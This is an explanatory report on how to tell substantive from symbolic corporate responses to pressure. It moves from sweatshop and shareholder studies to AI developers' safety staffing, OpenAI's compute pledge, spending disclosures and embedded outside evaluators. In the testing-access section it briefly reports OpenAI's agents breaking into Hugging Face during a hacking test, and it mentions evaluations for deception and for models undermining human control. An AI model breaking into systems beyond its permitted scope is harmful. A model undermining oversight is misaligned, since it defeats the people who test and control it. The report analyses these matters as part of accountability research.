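The best-known application to activist pressure is Harrison and Scorse (2010), *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, which found that campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s led to large real wage increases at targeted Indonesian factories. The campaigns also had drawbacks, including lower profits and investment. The 2004 working paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, describes an earlier version of the analysis in detail.

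Harrison and Scorse had to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of a much larger change, the doubling of Indonesia's real minimum wage. Indonesia raised it in response to a US threat to withdraw the country's tariff privileges over workers' rights, so wages would have risen in the 1990s even without activists. But the minimum wage applied to all manufacturers, while the activists concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing, and brands such as Nike were more exposed to bad publicity than a workshop selling to local shops. Harrison and Scorse therefore asked whether unskilled wages grew faster at foreign-owned or exporting plants in these three industries than elsewhere. They classified plants by their owners and markets in 1990, so that later changes in either could not affect the groups.

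The data came from a compulsory government survey of plants with more than 20 employees. Employers had a reason to overstate wages, since underpaying was illegal, but around half of the plants reported paying less than the minimum. Household surveys suggested similar rates of violation, which makes the figures more credible.

Between 1990 and 1996, wages at the exposed plants grew 9 to 14 percent faster than at other plants, after accounting for how far each plant had to raise pay to reach the new minimum. Controlling for workers' education and changes in plant size and equipment widened the gap to between 12 and 17 percentage points. The minimum wage itself raised wages by about 25 percent, a larger effect than that of the activism.

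Two comparisons make it less likely that the raises merely coincided with activist pressure. A boom in textiles should have raised skilled workers' pay too, but their pay did not respond. Activists had little reason to pursue textile, footwear and clothing plants that sold only within Indonesia, and those plants gave smaller raises than domestic plants in other industries. The plants exposed to activist pressure also did not cut benefits to recover the cost of the raises.

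The design is weakest for the period before 1990. The survey did not record which plants exported until that year, so Harrison and Scorse had to make assumptions about export status to extend the data back to 1988. This left them little chance to check whether wages at exposed plants and other plants had been following the same trend. Wages at the exposed plants also started low, with foreign-owned ones paying about half as much as foreign-owned plants in other industries, so some of the gain could be catching up. The main comparison covers only plants that stayed open throughout, and in the working paper the exposed plants were more likely to close. The estimate therefore applies only to workers whose factories survived, although Harrison and Scorse found that new jobs at surviving plants made up for those lost in closures.

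Even with these doubts, this is good evidence of a substantive response, because the outcome is what the activists demanded and it cost the factories money every month.

### When companies settle with activists

An American company that receives a shareholder proposal can let it go to a vote, ask the markets regulator for permission to leave it off the ballot, or negotiate with the activist, who withdraws the proposal if they reach a settlement. Parthiban David, Matt Bloom and Amy Hillman examined such settlements in *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* (2007). They found that managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim, but that companies that received proposals went on to have worse social performance ratings. They inferred that settlements may be largely symbolic, a way for managers to appear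 to conform while protecting their core policies.

The inference could be right, but David and colleagues did not observe whether companies kept the terms of each settlement. A company might agree to publish a report on toxic waste and do so on time, but its overall rating might still fall because of a strike. The settlement would then look symbolic even though the company had kept its promise.

The ratings may also have responded to the activism itself. *How does naming and shaming by social movements influence corporations* (Economic Sociology & Political Economy, 2014), a summary of research on American firms, reports that anti-sweatshop campaigns affected specialised ratings of corporate responsibility. If a campaign draws analysts' attention to old problems, the rating can fall while conduct stays the same or improves. Selection could also explain a fall in ratings after activism, since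 activists may file proposals at companies whose performance is already getting worse.

In a stronger test, the researcher would record what the company promised in return for each proposal's withdrawal, and by when, then check that promise against an operational record. Companies where a similar proposal went to a vote and lost would make a reasonable comparison group, though managers may settle mainly when the demand would cost little to meet.

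### Scattered demands

Pressure on a company often comes from several groups that want different things. Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026), in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, tested whether this makes a substantive response less likely. They measured how scattered the proposals at a company were by squaring each issue's share of the total, adding up the squares and subtracting the sum from 1. If a company receives two proposals on labour rights, one on carbon emissions and one on animal welfare, the result is:

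1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.625

Nine proposals on labour rights and one on emissions would give only 0.18. A second version of the measure uses the types of groups that filed the proposals, such as unions, pension funds and religious organisations.

Bams and colleagues then used a program to sort the companies in each industry by how similar their social and environmental data were. It produced three types every time. "Substantive" companies had the best outcomes, "symbolic" ones had many policies but poor outcomes, and "compliance" companies were moderate on both. When the spread of issues was one standard deviation higher, the share of companies classed as substantive the next year was 7.7 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 42.8 percent. The drop was 7.5 points for the spread of groups. Companies facing scattered demands adopted more policies on matters such as carbon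 emissions and safety, but they had more workplace accidents and higher emissions of some air pollutants.

Bams and colleagues call this an event study, but their model relates the spread of proposals in one year to the company's class in the next. It does not track companies before and after a campaign. All 785 yearly observations come from companies that received proposals, so the results compare scattered with concentrated pressure and do not show whether pressure works better than no pressure.

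The classification also counts safety training as symbolic and accident rates as substantive, so if a company spends heavily on training, its response counts as symbolic until accidents fall. With a gap of only one year, some of these companies may be slow to improve. That would explain new policies without better results, but not why results got worse.

Badly run companies might attract complaints of every kind, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Bams and colleagues used an *instrument*, something that changes the pressure on a company but has no other link to its conduct. A few individual activists send nearly identical proposals to many companies in waves, so a company's own record should have little to do with whether it receives one. With this instrument, the estimated drops were 7.7 and 12.9 points. However, a wave also increases the number of proposals a company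 receives, which could affect its response even if the demands were no more scattered. The researchers also used the same yes-or-no instrument for both the spread of issues and the spread of groups, so they can't tell which one matters.

*Competing Voices, Persistent Gaps* (*Business & Society*, 2025) examines whether gaps between a company's environmental or social claims and its conduct occur, and persist, when its shareholder activists have different orientations. Persistence is more informative than occurrence, because a gap opens whenever a company announces something it has yet to do, and a sincere company should close the gap as it carries out the work.

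A change in the rules can provide a better test than activists' own choices. *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the number of environmental, social and governance proposals reaching a vote fell by 22 percent in the 2025 season, after new guidance from the US markets regulator. If proposals had been sustaining good conduct, conduct should now worsen most at companies that used to receive many of them. But the guidance applied to every company at once, so the test depends on comparing heavily targeted companies with others. Other pressures also shifted that year, as shareholders at Apple, Costco and elsewhere filed proposals to end diversity programmes.

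### How long to wait

A response that looks symbolic after one year can look substantive after ten. Nike spent years denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999, and in 2001 it set up a board committee on corporate responsibility and began publishing an annual corporate responsibility report. An analyst in 2001 could reasonably have called the committee and report symbolic, but Nike also audited the factories more than 600 times in the five years after adopting the code and became one of the companies most willing to deal with activists.

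McDonnell, King and Soule tested whether this pattern is common. In their sample, companies that faced more boycotts and proposals were more likely to start a social responsibility report or create a board committee on social responsibility. They then matched 121 companies that adopted one of these measures with 121 that seemed equally likely to do so but had not. They scored each company's treatment of social proposals on a scale from −1 (it tried to exclude all of them) to 1 (it conceded all of them).

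Adopters' scores rose by 0.232 relative to those of the comparison companies, mostly because the comparison companies' scores fell by 0.147. The adopters' own scores rose by only about 0.085. The gap was still 0.212 four years after adoption, though only 146 of the 242 matched cases remained in the analysis. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a committee makes particular directors answerable for social issues and that a report gives outsiders facts to use against the company. A structure that managers adopted to protect themselves may therefore give later activists more influence.

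McDonnell and colleagues observed each company only once before adoption and once after, so they cannot rule out that adopters were already becoming more open. The meaning of the score is also uncertain, because a withdrawn proposal counts as a concession, and David, Bloom and Hillman suspected these settlements of being symbolic. Adopters' social responsibility ratings did not rise. McDonnell and colleagues take this as evidence that a general improvement in conduct does not explain the greater openness, but it also means that their data show no improvement in conduct. The finding is good evidence that a committee can change how a company treats its critics. It doesn't contradict Westphal's interviews with directors, which suggest that such committees seldom influence strategy.

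The right time to measure a response depends on the outcome. A company can issue a press release within days and change a budget at the next annual round, but replacing a furnace may take five years. A study that measures all outcomes after twelve months will find more symbolic responses than one that measures them later. Over a longer period, however, new laws, new managers and new campaigns make it harder to say what caused the change. The best approach is to set a measurement date for each outcome in advance and report the early results as provisional.

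### When there are only a few companies

When an industry has too few companies to average over, say one target and seven others, a researcher can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of the others that closely tracked the target before the campaign. If the target emitted 100 units a year while one competitor emitted 120 and another 80, an equal mix of the two would match it. The match is convincing only if it holds over many years, since almost any mix will fit two or three data points.

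To judge whether the gap after the campaign is unusual, the researcher repeats the exercise for each of the other seven companies, as if activists had targeted that one instead. If the real target shows the largest gap of the eight, the probability of that happening by chance is one in eight. Lowering that figure requires more companies or more campaigns, however careful the measurement. Monthly data helps to establish the earlier trend, but sixty months from one company are not independent cases. Few companies train the most capable AI models, so the same limit applies to studies of them.

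Comparisons within a company can also help show that pressure caused a change. If campaigners demanded cleaner water and never mentioned air pollution, a company that was responding to them should have improved its water treatment more than its air filters. Harrison and Scorse use the same logic when they compare unskilled and skilled wages. If a company cleaned up only the plants that campaigners visited, that would be evidence both that the pressure worked and that the response was narrow.

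Dates and documents sometimes show whether pressure caused a change. If the board approved the new treatment plant six months before the first protest, the protest did not cause the decision, though fear of one might have. If engineers had asked for the plant three years in a row, and the board refused until the week after a boycott began, the boycott probably prompted the approval. A researcher should write down what each explanation predicts before opening the files, because it is easy to fit a story to a single company afterwards.

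## Safety staff, compute and spending at AI developers

An *AI developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, needs staff, money and *compute* (the computing capacity used to train, study and run models) for its safety work. Records of the resources it devotes to safety are evidence of effort. A developer that moves a tenth of its researchers and chips from new products to safety has given up some product development, however it describes the move publicly.

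Figures on safety staff, compute and spending don't measure results. A developer could double its safety staff and still release a more dangerous model if the new staff worked on the wrong problem or managers overruled them. It could also get more safety work done with fewer people by giving some of it to AI. Developers publish few of these figures, so outsiders often have to piece them together from sources meant for other purposes.

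### Counting safety staff

The easiest staffing figures to get are those that companies volunteer. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that it employed "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). That could mean 200 or 900. To tell whether the group has grown faster or slower than the rest of Anthropic, readers would also need a definition of safety staff, the company's total headcount and earlier figures.

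Outsiders have four other sources, each with a different weakness.

| Source | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Staff, as the company defines them | The company chooses the definition and the date |
| Job postings | Jobs the company wants to fill | One posting may produce ten hires or none |
| Professional profiles | People who describe their jobs online | Vague titles and out-of-date pages |
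| Authorship | People who publish | Leaves out anyone whose work stays internal |
| Departures | People who leave and talk about it | Leaves out quiet exits and new arrivals |

Job postings are the best organised of these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, according to its *Leading AI companies*. An archive like this preserves postings after a company takes them down, so researchers can count the openings from before a campaign or scandal.

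Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the roles open in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The published breakdown has no category for safety, so the research percentages give at most a rough upper limit on openings for safety researchers and do not cover safety jobs outside research.

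Research can make up a small share of a developer's job openings even as the number of research openings grows. If a developer has 100 openings, 20 of them in research, and a year later has 400, 48 of them in research, the research share has dropped from 20 to 12 percent while the number of research openings has more than doubled. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that postings describe the jobs a company is trying to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 open roles might be large and growing, or it might not exist yet.

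Professional profiles can show who was actually hired. Baker and colleagues used profile data to estimate the diversity of companies' workforces, and a researcher could use the same kind of data to reconstruct a safety team year by year. But AI developers give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", whether or not they work on safety. Author lists help, since a paper on detecting deception in models shows what its authors work on, but people who test models before release or investigate abusive customers may never publish anything.

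Departures attract the most press coverage. In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its main team for long-term safety research, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, counted at least six other safety researchers from different teams who had left in recent months. That count means little without knowing the size of the group and how quickly other staff were leaving. At a company where a tenth of all researchers leave every year, losing six out of 60 safety researchers would be unremarkable, but losing six out of 20 would be unusual.

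People's reasons for leaving are more informative than the number who leave. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the news site Vox that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership to handle very powerful AI responsibly. Silence from the others would have been poor evidence that they were content because, Kahn reports, departing staff had to sign agreements letting OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

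### What counts as safety

Anthropic's 32 job openings in the Axios story were for people who stop customers from misusing its models. The company wanted analysts who specialise in explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. These are safety jobs, but a critic who worries that AI systems will escape human control would want to know about researchers in *alignment*, who try to make AI systems do what people intend.

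The table shows how much this matters at an invented developer with 2,000 employees.

| Group | Staff | Running total | Running share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 40 | 100 | 5% |
| Detecting and blocking misuse, including content moderation | 200 | 300 | 15% |
| Information security | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The company could truthfully announce 60 safety staff or 400. It could also double the larger number without hiring a single alignment researcher.

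Each of these groups does real work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named biological attacks as the most worrying kind of misuse, and someone has to watch for them. The right definition of safety staff depends on what the people pressing the company asked for, as it did for companies leaving Russia. Some roles are stronger evidence of concern for AI safety than others. A developer without that concern would still hire fraud analysts to protect its revenue, as any large online business does, and security engineers to protect its trade secrets. It would have less reason to pay for research on how to control systems that do not exist yet.

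A company can change its count of safety staff by renaming a team, even without meaning to mislead anyone. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and said researchers and engineers from the previous alignment team were joining it. Jan Leike, who had led the old team and would co-lead the new one, wrote that most of the old team had moved across, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). An analyst who counted Superalignment staff would have recorded an increase from zero, though many of those people had only changed teams.

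Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members, and told them it was reassigning them within the company. The team's headcount went back to zero, but some members may have continued the same research under another manager.

Researchers can classify staff by the work they do, whatever their team is called. They can code job descriptions and papers by task, then recode earlier years by the same rules. Following named individuals through a reorganisation is slower, but it shows who still does safety work a year later.

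### Safety's share of published research

Papers and blog posts are easier to count than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted in January 2026, covers 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. A program collected each title and date. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, then estimated from the title alone how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded each safety estimate to yes or no, then fitted a curve to each company's results to estimate the share of safety work over time, with a margin of error.

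The trends in the study's chart of these shares contradict the companies' reputations. Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly but stayed well below the other two. The study concludes that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

The study's main weakness, which its author acknowledges, is that a publication means something different at each company. DeepMind lists its papers in an index, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their websites, and OpenAI seems to be choosier. The author also suggests that Anthropic's safety research may not have shrunk, because the teams that build products such as Claude Code may just have started to publish more. The author describes the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an outside scorecard, as a much better version of the exercise.

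The program also missed a lot of Anthropic's safety research, which appears only on a separate alignment website that the program did not search. DeepMind does a great deal of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The margins of error for the companies overlap or nearly overlap. Rounding also loses information, since ten titles that are each 45 percent likely to be about safety count as zero safety papers instead of four or five.

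Secrecy is the hardest problem to fix. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research private, and fewer reasons to hide safety research. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 5 of the capabilities projects. Safety makes up 20 percent of its research and 80 percent of its publications. If it publishes 20 capabilities projects the next year, safety's share of publications drops to 50 percent, even though the mix of research is the same. A fall like Anthropic's is a good reason to ask the company for staff figures, but it is weak evidence that safety's share of the company's research has shrunk.

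### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-documented promise of resources for AI safety when it set up its Superalignment team. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than humans. It described the team as its main research bet but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

OpenAI's pledge specifies an amount and a period, which is more than most corporate pledges do. Its baseline is the compute that the company had secured by July 2023, but the announcement includes no figure for that baseline and no way for outsiders to check how much compute the company put toward the pledge.

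The promise was useful to OpenAI from the start. In their April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". These passages, and later ones from the investigation, appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary that quotes the article at length.

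Kahn's report appeared in Fortune in May 2024, within days of OpenAI disbanding the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

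Leike had already complained publicly after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed and said the problems got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work at the company. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's beginnings. If the shortage began in November, the reason may be that the team lost its strongest advocate in a power struggle, but a shortage from the start would suggest that OpenAI may never have planned to deliver the compute.

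According to The New Yorker, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. Mowshowitz quotes the company as disputing this.

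Nearly all of this evidence comes from people on one side of an internal argument over resources. Most of them are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. But the accounts agree on the main point, and OpenAI has the allocation records that could disprove them.

### How a fixed promise shrinks

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody settled what the promise was. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. Many people understood the promise to be even more generous. The South China Morning Post described a project that would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Leike, in a post quoted by AIwire, wrote "20% of compute" without mentioning the baseline.

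These readings differ widely because AI developers' use of compute grows so fast. Suppose a developer has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the promise, then uses 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in successive years. The table shows the share of each year's compute that safety would get.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
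| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| A fifth of all compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The most generous reading is worth 40 times as much as the least generous one. Growth this fast is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Computing capacity probably grew faster than spending, since newer chips do more work per dollar.

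A developer that has made such a promise also gains by waiting. Handing over all 20 units would take a fifth of its compute in the first year but less than 1 percent in the fourth. A company could neglect the work while the units were a large share of its compute, deliver all 20 at the end and truthfully announce that it had kept its promise.

On the narrowest reading, the press reports do not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Five units out of 300 is 1.7 percent, which is within the New Yorker's range. The four-year period doesn't end until July 2027, and OpenAI promised the compute to a problem rather than a team, so work elsewhere in the company could count towards the total.

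Other evidence fits this charitable reading badly. If OpenAI had meant only 5 percent a year, Murati would have had little reason to call the commitment unrealistic. If it had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have been odd to disband its main alignment team in the first. The refused requests may be the strongest evidence, because they don't depend on any percentage. The team asked for capacity to do work that OpenAI had called vital, and managers decided to use it for something else. The pledge to the team was therefore symbolic by the working definition. Its wording makes it almost impossible to tell whether OpenAI also broke its literal terms.

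A better pledge would promise a share of the computing power used each year and name the unit of measurement. Chip counts can mislead because chips differ in speed. If a safety team gets 10 percent of a company's chips, but those chips run at a fifth of the speed of the others, the team has only about 2 percent of the computing power. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its own estimates by converting all chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. A developer could report safety compute in H100 equivalents every quarter.

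### What the accounts disclose

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but outsiders can estimate one part of it. The cost of the final training run for a model follows from how much calculation the run needed:

cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied this to companies whose total research compute they knew or had estimated. Final runs took up about 10 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, data generation and models that the companies never released. Compute for safety research is mostly in that remainder, so it can't be estimated from released models. A literal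 fifth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have been worth about $1 billion, twice what it spent on the final runs.

Epoch AI has also broken down total spending at three developers, using share prospectuses for the two Chinese companies and press reports for Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
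| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included under staff | 27% | 15% |

The breakdown has no category for safety. The Anthropic column is also speculative because it rests partly on projections the company made shortly before the end of the year.

Anthropic has since published audited accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its public share offering. A prospectus is a better source than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it. Compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*,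 reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million.

These totals combine safety with everything else, so a single figure for compute and infrastructure doesn't show how much of it ran safety experiments. American accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety. Companies usually sort their expenses by function, such as research, sales and administration, so a safety researcher's pay would normally be counted under research. The cover of the prospectus describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' interests, but doesn't set a minimum for spending on safety.

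The accounts are still useful for judging scale. The misuse jobs in the Axios story paid in the mid to upper $200,000s. If Anthropic's "hundreds" of safety staff means 200 to 900 people on about $275,000 each, their salaries for half a year come to between $28 million and $124 million, or 0.3 to 1.4 percent of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure over the same six months. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate leaves out shares, which may be worth more than the salaries, and because researchers often earn more than analysts. OpenAI advertised up to $445,000 for a specialist in biological and chemical risks. Even so, a developer could double its safety staff without much effect on its total costs, while moving a tenth of its compute to safety would be a serious sacrifice.

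Total spending can also be used to check whether a safety budget is keeping pace with a company's growth. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An annual safety compute budget of $43 million would have been about a tenth of the 2023 total, but only about a tenth of 1 percent of a year's spending at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

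Profit matters too, because a company that is losing money can say it can't afford more safety work. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so lack of money would be a poor excuse, though a shortage of chips or qualified people might be a valid reason.

Prospectuses are biased too, because investors want to hear that costs are under control. This gives a company a reason to understate to investors how much it would give up for safety, even if it overstates this to campaigners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If a company makes a large commitment to the public but describes it to investors as a minor expense, an analyst should probably believe the version for investors.

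### Can anyone separate safety from capabilities?

Many people in the industry would object that these counts assume a boundary between safety work and other development work that does not exist. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed a "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more testing of the models it was building and less theory about future ones. If safety is part of building every model, a developer with a small safety team may be doing more for safety than one with a large team that the rest of the company ignores.

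The objection has some force because much of the work serves both purposes. Before 2023, OpenAI's alignment research had three parts: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. Human feedback makes a model less likely to give dangerous answers, but it also makes the model pleasant enough to sell. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. The total for safety therefore depends largely on how this work is classified.

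The usual reply is that a rough category is good enough for spotting trends, provided the analyst applies it the same way every year. That is true only while the mixed work stays about the same size. Suppose a developer divides its research compute like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 5% | 3% |
| Both purposes | 20% | 40% |
| Capabilities only | 75% | 57% |

Safety's share fell from 5 to 3 percent if mixed work is excluded, but rose from 25 to 43 percent if it is included. Both ways of counting are consistent from year to year, so an analyst should report both totals and claim a trend only when they move in the same direction.

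When they disagree, it can help to ask what the developer would have done without pressure over safety. It would still have paid for most of the mixed work, because customers want models that follow instructions. Work with no obvious commercial use, such as training a deceptive model to see whether tests catch it, is better evidence of a response to pressure, though it may still do less good than ordinary product work that happens to make models safer.

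Developers have little basis for arguing that the boundary can't be drawn. OpenAI drew it in 2023, when it described the Superalignment team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic drew one when it counted hundreds of people as dedicated to safety. Someone at Anthropic must have decided whom to include, and the company could publish that rule along with the number.

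## Testing access that AI developers give to outsiders

A developer that won't publish figures on its safety work can still let outsiders examine that work. *Testing access* is what an outside evaluator may see, run and publish about a developer's models and practices. A developer can truthfully announce that it allows outside testing whether it lends a friendly consultancy its finished model for a week or lets a team of critics read its internal records all year and publish what they find. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to record each part of the arrangement.

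| Part | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | One evaluator the company likes | Several evaluators, whose staff the company approves | Evaluators an outside body assigns, with refusals made public |
| When | After release | Shortly before release | During training and internal use as well |
| What they see | The finished model, as customers see it | Early versions and selected documents | Any model, record or employee that bears on the question |
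| How long | Days | Weeks or months | Continuously |
| Who pays | The company, through a fee it can withdraw | The evaluator's own donors | A pooled or government fund |
| Who controls publication | The company, which can block a report | The evaluator, but the company can delay or redact | The evaluator, with an independent referee for disputed cuts |

As with pledges, a single score for access would hide too much. For example, the public may learn nothing from an evaluator who reads everything for a year but needs permission to publish. Refusals are the hardest part to record because companies announce the evaluators they admit, and those they turn away may keep quiet in the hope of being invited later.

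The timing of access matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warning signs, which a test of the model alone can't reveal.

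### Early promises of testing before release

Companies have promised outside testing since at least 2023. That July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Neither promise specified which versions testers would get or whether a bad result would stop a release.

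The companies were slow to deliver. Politico reported in April 2024 that the UK's AI Safety Institute still could not test most leading developers' models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, said of its early work with developers that confidentiality agreements covered all of it and that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before launch. (Both have since changed their names, to the AI Security Institute in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US.)

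By 2025, early access had become more common. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes as outside testers it had worked with. Testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as launch candidates.

Government institutes have the advantage of taxpayer funding. But the 2024 agreements were voluntary, so an institute that published a harsh report risked losing access to the next model.

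### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outsiders much more access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge, which commits Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

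Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work on these terms. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. This arrangement is close to the strong form on timing and on what evaluators see, but middling on publication.

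Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and, as Gyges objects, can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Anthropic gives new evaluators weaker rights to publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the company's explanation that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*,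 reports that it thinks pooled or government money would be better. A new evaluator that needs both the company's fee and its permission to publish is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

OpenAI announced its arrangements a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring this behaviour out, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

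Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see:

- a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their unedited written reasoning
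- selected internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing
- documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This partly addresses the problem of hidden refusals. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

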